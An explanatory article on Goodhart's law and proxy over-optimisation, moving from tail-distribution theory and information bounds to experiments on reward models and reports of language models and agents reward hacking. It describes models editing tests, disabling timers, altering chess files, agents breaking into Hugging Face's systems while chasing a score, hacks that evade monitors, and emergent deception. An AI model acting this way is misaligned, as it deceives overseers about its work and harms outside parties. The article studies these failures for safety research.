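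Under the heavy-tailed error, the top one in a million options score at least 7.4. The goal value ranges from 0 to 1, so most of that score must be error. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 6.4 to reach 7.4, and it is only 1.4 times as likely to get one as an option with a goal value of 0 is to get the 7.4 it needs. Under the normal error, the top one in a million score at least about 1.15. An option with a goal value of 0 would need an error 28 standard deviations above the average to reach that score, which in practice never happens.

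Among the selected options, a higher score can even indicate a lower goal value. Options with a lower goal value need a larger error to be selected, and a power-law error tends to exceed the minimum needed by an amount proportional to that minimum. Among options that score at least 2 in the example, those with a goal value of 0 have an average score of 3.33, compared with 2.67 for those with a goal value of 1.

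El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for when to stop. If the correlation is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. This threshold is about half of all options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent for 0.99. To keep only the top 1 per cent safely, a designer would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious for the example above, where the goal kept rising until the selection narrowed to the top 3 or 4 per cent, and far too cautious when the goal also has a power-law tail. In one such case, with a correlation of 0.99999, harm began only when the selection reached around one in four million. With normal errors and a normal goal, a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until the selection reaches about one in 50 billion, and the goal continues to rise beyond that.

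### The regimes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies these patterns by what happens as selection becomes stricter without limit.

| Regime | What happens in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
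| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | The expected goal approaches its minimum | Large errors that occur mostly where the goal is low |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" and "strong" differently. They call the effect weak when further selection is merely useless, and strong when the correlation among the top options turns negative. The effect in the heavy-tailed column of the earlier table is therefore strong by their definition but weak by the later one, because the goal falls to its average of 0.5 rather than to 0.

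Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar limits. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, strict selection leaves the expected goal at its original average. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as selection becomes stricter. They also examined the tails of *reward models*, networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. One model with 7 billion parameters gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify. The roughly normal scores are mild evidence for light tails in the reward models of that time. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and 16,000 samples reveal little about one-in-a-million events.

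### When the error depends on the goal

These results rely heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably false for most real proxies. Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems not to hold in practice, and Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it in two cases.

In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal but correlated. If they have variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

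m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which makes the multiplier positive. But the multiplier is positive whenever the proxy is positively correlated with the goal before selection, because a + c is their covariance. So for jointly normal quantities, any proxy that is useful at the start remains useful at every level of selection.

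In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. The expected goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, at a rate of about 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes how quickly the error's tail thins out. At a threshold of m = 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 and about 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail therefore does more damage, the opposite of what happens under independence. To predict how bad the outcome will be, a designer needs to know where the large errors fall as well as how heavy the tail is.

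El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the goal can be arbitrarily negative. The measure's error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal. Only how heavy the error's tail is changes, and it is heaviest for the worst options. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal falls to minus infinity. The measure would still pass the usual checks that it is unbiased and fairly precise at every value of the goal.

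They also give a simulation in which dependence arises by itself. A program recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The developers' test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the best test score (61,099) had a satisfaction score of only 986, while the best available version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not claim that this toy model is compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show how a feedback loop left out of a fixed test can produce a very large error in the very version that the test selects.

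### How much information a safe objective needs

If proxies fail because they contain errors, a designer could try to remove the errors by supplying more information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information would be enough for a very capable system. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and always finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must choose the proxy in advance, without knowing the environment as well as the agent does.

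Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the expected true reward when the fully capable agent maximises a goal unrelated to what people want, even if it is the best such goal. That agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary target, and the researchers expect the result to be far worse than that of the untrained robot.

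A performance is *catastrophic* if its expected true reward is below a safety threshold V†. This threshold lies between the baselines, at least V̄ + σ̄/2 and at most V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the arbitrary goal. How bad a performance must be to count as catastrophic therefore depends on where the threshold is set. If it is set at V₀, a performance slightly worse than leaving things alone counts.

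One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a disastrous blackout. An incompetent agent could not do this because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

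The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

The information is in bits. The designer's message, such as a set of human judgements, must be at least this long. KL(p, q) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, and it measures how far apart they are:

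KL(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This term is roughly the amount of information needed to specify one acceptable outcome. If only 1 outcome in 100 is acceptable, a designer who wants to be certain of specifying one needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A designer who accepts a 50% chance needs about 2.3 bits.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An acceptable outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer must also identify a second choice, a third and so on. In a simplified version of the proof, Marklund and colleagues sort the outcomes at random into L groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer does not know which one, and so must provide useful guidance for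 every group, which takes L times as much guidance as a single group would.

### Testing the bound

The theorem gives a lower bound, and whether it should worry a designer depends on its inputs. For example, with a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the KL factor is 2.33 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. A person's choice between two given options conveys at most one bit, so collecting this much would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which would be expensive but feasible for a large company.

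| Baseline term | Attainability | Least information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.000000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 million bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10³⁰ bits |

Marklund and colleagues reach a far more pessimistic conclusion about the coding agent. An outcome in that example is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, they think the designer would have to list perhaps millions or billions of them, and millions of terabytes would be too much to specify.

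A list of that length corresponds to an attainability between about one in a million and one in a billion. With the other numbers as above, even one in a billion gives a bound of only 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes. The rest of the difference comes from the terabyte figure, which is doubtful. The KL factor measures how many bits are needed to find an acceptable outcome, which depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are and not on how long each one takes to write down. A film may fill several gigabytes, but if one film in a thousand is suitable for children, about ten bits are enough to pick out a suitable one from a shared catalogue. The factor also grows very slowly. Making the baseline ten million times smaller, as in the table's third row, multiplies the bound only by six. For the KL factor to reach one terabyte, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power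 of 16 trillion. It could be that small if a long record is acceptable only when a vast number of separate details are all right, but Marklund and colleagues do not estimate how rare acceptable records are.

The attainability factor gives their conclusion better support. If a record contains the results of 100 fair coin tosses, no agent can bring about any particular record with a probability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the bound exceeds anything a designer could supply. Real records contain much more randomness than that. But this argument treats two records that differ in one coin toss as entirely separate cases, which the theorem also does by assumption.

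### Learning from similar outcomes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that a designer disapproves of a blackout on Monday, for example, would reveal nothing about whether they disapprove of one on Tuesday. People and trained reward models generalise much better than this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

The second theorem partly relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound has the same form, but attainability is now the probability that the agent can reach some outcome in the cell.

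Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes into cells need not reduce the bound much, even though a large target is usually easier to hit than a point. They consider environments without chance, where each outcome is either attainable or not, and assume that an agent that can reach one outcome in a cell can reach them all. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so a factor of a million is not reduced.

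That assumption carries the argument. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If they are attainable only together, the bound is still 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them with a probability of 63 per cent, and the bound drops to less than 4 bits. (A low bound would not prove that 4 bits are enough, only that this theorem no longer shows otherwise.)

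Independence seems closer to the truth for details that nobody cares about. An agent may be unable to make a user type a particular sentence next March, but it can keep the grid stable whatever the user types. Marklund and colleagues could best reply that a cell must contain only equally good outcomes, whereas "the grid is stable" also covers futures in which the agent has disabled the protective shutdowns and been lucky so far. Cells narrow enough to exclude every such case may be hard to reach, and the designer finds it difficult to decide what to exclude. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how neatly human values divide up the possible futures, which the theorem takes as given.

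### Between too little and too much

Marklund and colleagues also show that a poor proxy can be worth using if the agent does not optimise it too hard. Their baseline is the policies that look best to somebody with no information. The agent can shift probability towards policies with a high proxy reward, but a KL-divergence penalty keeps it near the baseline. λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at the baseline and receives V₀, and larger values let it move further.

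Their "Goldilocks" theorem applies whenever the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value. However little information the designer is allowed to supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ make the agent do better than V₀. When all policies look equally good in advance, unlimited pressure leads to the fully capable agent of the earlier theorem. If the information also falls short of the bound, that agent ends in catastrophe, and some intermediate pressure does better than both zero and unlimited pressure.

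In the proof, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a factor η below 1, plus independent normal noise. As λ increases, expected true value initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the baseline policies. For two equally likely baseline policies with true values of 0.4 and 0.6, that variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1, expected true value initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ.

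This result is weaker than its name suggests. It shows only that some proxy, with some small amount of pressure, beats the baseline, possibly by very little. The proof uses a favourable proxy, whose errors are independent of the true reward, so a designer's own proxy may not beat the baseline. The result also does not give the best λ, which a designer would have to find by measuring the true reward, or a better proxy for it, as the pressure rises.

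The results about catastrophe concern an agent that keeps maximising a fixed objective with full knowledge of its environment. Marklund and colleagues say these results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but add that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy the model with frozen parameters. Such a model does not explicitly maximise its training objective while people use it, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a frozen model is safe. The answer depends partly on what the model learned during training, which a bound on the information in the objective cannot determine.

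## What experiments and current models show

To find the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the true goal as well as the proxy. With language models, this would normally mean paying people to judge a huge number of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a second model instead.

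### Measuring the turning point

Researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to judge pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers for a high proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

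They used two methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure in both cases by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, which for best-of-n sampling they calculate as log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score, R, closely follows these curves:

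best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation raises the gold score, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. As an illustration with invented values, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers then gives the largest gain, which is one standard deviation of the gold score. Picking the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66, and the best of about 24 million is no better than a single answer taken at random. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends downwards more gently. (It cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

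Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000 and its predictions held, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

The curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less orderly. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. For n between 100 and 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above the sponge, a ranking few people would agree with. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot capture the gap between the judge's labels and what people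 want.

Gold scores peaked higher with larger proxy models, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but proxies of every size performed little better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many different comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same ones did not.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with better answers. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy any faster. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

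Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which answers move outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

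If the fall comes from leaving familiar territory, new feedback along the way should postpone it. Gao and colleagues estimate by how much. Developers split training into k stages, each covering a distance of d/k, and train a new proxy for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain from reinforcement learning is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

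The new feedback adds βd log k. This formula can't hold for every k, because the gain would then grow without limit as training was divided more finely. The researchers did not test it.

### Later checks on the curves

Over-optimisation also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall as in reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences between answers in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for the reinforcement learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The effect remained after correcting for answer length, so length cannot be the only feature that these methods exploit.

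Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They consider answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the original policy can be no larger than

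σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever runs out first, the permitted divergence or the data, limits the gain. With little data, moving further from the original policy brings no benefit and may do harm.

To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 1.02, and a further 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it by 0.79. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels contained no noise.

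The theorem limits how high the peak can be but does not describe the fall beyond it, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Optimising such an estimate does not lower the true reward on average. Real proxies also have systematic errors, and the tail theorems show how much these errors can matter under strong selection. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human judges.

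### Sudden changes

A developer who sees smooth curves like these could stop optimising when the gold score levels off, but other experiments suggest there may be no such warning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the aeroplane game Riverraid and the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

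| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
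| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, cars had to join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controlled some of them. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars join, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made no progress. The smaller agents' behaviour gave no sign of this change. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*, and conclude that developers cannot rely on trends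 in weaker systems to predict how stronger ones will behave.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated after training. The exception was the motorway proxy that rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. A designer who checked only the correlation would therefore have approved most of the harmful proxies.

Some of the nine cases are disputable. For blood sugar, the proxy measures a patient's medical risk, while the "true" reward is the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment for a patient who is short of money, though another patient would call it good treatment. The epidemic case also depends on how much weight a government should give to political damage. The traffic cases are more convincing because hardly anyone would want a car to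 stay on the slip road indefinitely.

The results also depend on which kind of capability increases. When the Riverraid proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

Gao and colleagues saw smooth curves where Pan and colleagues saw jumps. One likely reason is that a language model answers thousands of different questions, so the average moves gradually even if the model switches abruptly to a worse kind of answer on some of them. The traffic agent has only one task, so a single new strategy can change its results abruptly. If so, a smooth average can hide sudden changes on particular tasks.

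Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. Each detector did poorly on at least one of the five problems. On the epidemic problem, one detector gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one only 45 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

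### Reward hacking by language models

The agents in these simulations had no information about their designers' wishes beyond the reward. Current language models can usually describe what a user wants, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence that this does not stop them from exploiting a faulty score. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave models programming and research tasks and found several of them tampering with the scoring. In one case, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program. Its program looked up the answer the scoring system had already calculated and disabled the means of timing it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

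How often o3 did this depended heavily on the tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a smaller set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent of runs. On one research task, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on the research tasks because it could read the entire scoring program, but those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. The figures are probably too low, because when METR compared its two detection methods on an older model's runs, each missed hacks that the other found.

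METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, which made almost no difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a hacking rate of 80 per cent with the original prompt and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the increase is three runs and could easily be chance, but a request that worked well should have produced a clear drop.

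The behaviour also appears outside METR's tasks. Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against a strong program, and some altered the game's files instead of playing better moves. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on adapted versions of that test, METR's, and two scenarios about shutting a model down. Its results were consistent with the originals. Across the scenarios, o3 hacked by far the most, often despite instructions not to. The study was small and used another language model to judge the results, so it supports the ranking better than any precise rate.

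Judging whether a model has cheated is difficult, because a very high score may come from a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of this ambiguity by setting tasks with no honest solution. They took two established collections of programming problems and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

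OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of impossible tasks that involved repairing real software projects, in which one test contradicted the instructions. It passed 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems made impossible in the same way. To pass, some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

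In general, the more capable models cheated more often, which fits the pattern that Pan and colleagues found. Skill may explain part of this, since an attempt to cheat counted only if it succeeded. But greater ability evidently does not have to bring more cheating, as Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more here than in METR's experiment. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under a strict one, while o3's rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain any faulty test. METR's prompts asked o3 to solve the task properly but gave it no alternative if it could not. This may explain much of the difference between the results, but the tasks also differed.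 On the large software projects, GPT-5 still cheated on 54 per cent of the contradictory tasks under a strict prompt.

Models also cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by reporting it as faulty. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

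These rates measure how often models cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. Few ordinary tasks are like that, so GPT-5's rate of three quarters does not apply to its programming work in general.

### What learning to hack does to other behaviour

METR described the cheating it saw from models in 2025 as relatively benign. A more worrying possibility is that a model rewarded for cheating also learns to misbehave in other ways. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that, under some conditions, models that learned to hack their training tasks also became deceptive, faked agreement with their training and took actions resembling sabotage.

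*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also finds that scores for misaligned behaviour rose clearly at about the time a model began to hack, and did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to. This suggests a link but does not prove that hacking caused the rise, because the runs in which a model discovers a hack may differ in other ways.

Better evidence comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers add a statement to the training prompts that presents hacking as acceptable in this setting. Models trained this way in *Shallow Beliefs* still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. One interpretation of why the same hacks had such different effects is that cheating against instructions teaches a model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not.

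The researchers then tried to produce the same protection without the prompt, by training a model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed that belief when questioned and maintained it in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack. So inoculation prompts change more than the opinions a model gives when asked.

Inoculation limits the damage from reward hacking but does not improve the objective, so a developer who relies on it still has a model that games its tests.

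### Comparing current models

Developers have known about these problems for some time, and the newest models differ widely. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the safety of AI systems, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison that defines reward hacking in close to the usual way. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

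Gray Swan's announcement gives slightly different figures, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent for the best models from those two companies. It lists GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two accounts may cover different sets of models. The discrepancy is very small compared with the gap between 4 and 60 per cent.

That gap is good evidence that developers' choices matter, because all these companies train large language models, yet some companies' models hack far less in the same scenarios. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also runs private tests for AI developers. It built 12 of the tracker's other tests with Nvidia, whose open models were among the worst for reward hacking, so the partnership has not visibly biased the results in Nvidia's favour.

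The absolute rates are harder to interpret because they come from 25 chosen scenarios, and o3's results in 2025 show how much the choice of tasks can change such a figure. An average also doesn't show how the hacks are distributed. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4 per cent, as does a model that cheats 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that a developer might repair, while the second could cheat on any task. The rate also doesn't measure harm, so a model that edits a test file could score the same as one that attacks another company's computers.

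### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large number of AI agents when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

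Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the weakness they were supposed to use. The developers of the test set had not intended this, since it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness is exploitable. The agents still looked for a general way to get a passing score. This resembles ImpossibleBench, except that the tasks were impossible by accident and the consequences reached a company outside the test. If agents under pressure to score look for another way when they cannot pass honestly, a reliable way to report a broken task may improve safety as well as being convenient. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest this too, but their models and tasks were very different.

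The finding about motives has limits. METR's investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the relevant activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that no important omission went unmarked. The written reasoning of the agents under investigation is useful evidence about their motives but may not be a complete account of them.

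### Fewer hacks, or worse ones

Some of this evidence suggests that developers are reducing reward hacking through training. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely hack in Gray Swan's scenarios, and Anthropic's models had already improved on ImpossibleBench between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Developers also have a commercial reason to continue, since customers do not want software that only appears to work.

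GPT-5's 76 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent come from different tests, so we can learn almost nothing about progress by comparing them. Models are much more likely to cheat on impossible tasks than on most others. To establish a trend, researchers would have to run the same tasks on successive models and keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them.

METR argued in 2025 that if developers penalise a model for each hack a monitor finds, training favours the hacks that the monitor misses. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors based on language models caught between 42 and 65 per cent of the cheating on large software projects. If training removed exactly the hacks that such a monitor catches, at least a third would remain and the monitor would report none. METR cites experiments in which models under strong pressure of this kind learned to evade the monitor.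 It recommends that developers who discover a hack repair the faulty scoring instead of punishing the model. This removes the opportunity for the hack without teaching the model to conceal it, but only works for hacks that somebody has discovered.

The Hugging Face incident is the main evidence that the remaining cases are becoming more serious. In METR's 2025 examples, the models affected only the test in progress and often described openly what they were doing. A year later, agents pursuing a score attacked an outside company. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post that one of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot". But a single incident cannot establish a trend, and this one began with agents assigned to break into software.

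Both could easily be true. A lower rate does not guarantee fewer hacks. If the rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while agents carry out ten times as many tasks, the number of hacks stays the same. And as agents gain skills and access, each remaining hack can do more damage. The evidence for improvement is strongest for familiar kinds of cheating at the companies that have worked hardest on them, and much weaker for rare hacks by very capable agents, which a test with 25 scenarios is unlikely to catch.

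## What a safety bound is

Developers who cannot fully trust an objective can also limit what a system may do while maximising it. A *safety bound* is a stated limit on behaviour, conditions, risk or optimisation, together with the claim that the system is safe within that limit. For example, a chemical company might let a program run a reactor for the highest profit as long as the temperature never exceeds 200 °C. The claim can be wrong. If the reactor can burst at 180 °C, the program could burst it while staying within the limit.

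### Five uses of the term

Engineers and AI researchers use the term, or close relatives of it, for five different things.

| What the bound limits | Example |
|---|---|
| The states a system may enter | A reactor must stay at or below 200 °C |
| The conditions of use | A driverless shuttle may run only in daylight and within one district |
| The probability of harm | The chance of a collision must be at most one in a million per journey |
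| Optimisation pressure | A program may choose the best of at most 100 draft answers |
| Capability without extra safeguards | Once a model can break into well-defended computers unaided, its developer must restrict access to it |

Limits on states and limits on conditions need different kinds of enforcement. The reactor program can enforce its limit by turning down the heat, but the shuttle has no control over when it gets dark, so it has to detect the change and pull over.

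A limit on probability allows violations but sets how rare they must be. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) calls a vehicle "ε-almost safe" in a set of states if the set contains no unsafe states, such as collisions, and the vehicle's chance of leaving it is, roughly, at most ε per sampled step. Testers see only a finite number of steps, so they must also state how confident they are in the limit. If they sample 2,995 independent steps and the vehicle never leaves the set, they can be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most 0.001. The result applies only to the driving conditions they sampled.

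A cap on optimisation pressure makes the search less likely to reach the extreme proxy scores at which Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. It does this without specifying any forbidden outcomes.

Crossing a capability threshold changes what the developer has to do. It does not mean the model has broken a rule, and the model may still be safe to use if the new safeguards work.

### Penalties, targets and averages

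Designers often write a safety concern into the objective as a penalty, which is weaker than a limit. Suppose the reactor program can run at 190 °C, which earns 100 a day, or at 230 °C, which earns 140. The company can either subtract 50 from the objective for each day above 200 °C or remove such plans from the program's options. At first, both methods keep the reactor at 190 °C. If the price of the product later doubles, and earnings double with it, the hotter plan scores 230 after the penalty and the cooler one scores 200, so only removing the hotter plan still keeps the reactor at 190 °C.

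| Rule | Value at 190 °C | Value at 230 °C | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50, original price | 100 | 140 − 50 = 90 | 190 °C |
| Penalty of 50, doubled price | 200 | 280 − 50 = 230 | 230 °C |
| Hard limit, original price | 100 | Not an option | 190 °C |
| Hard limit, doubled price | 200 | Not an option | 190 °C |

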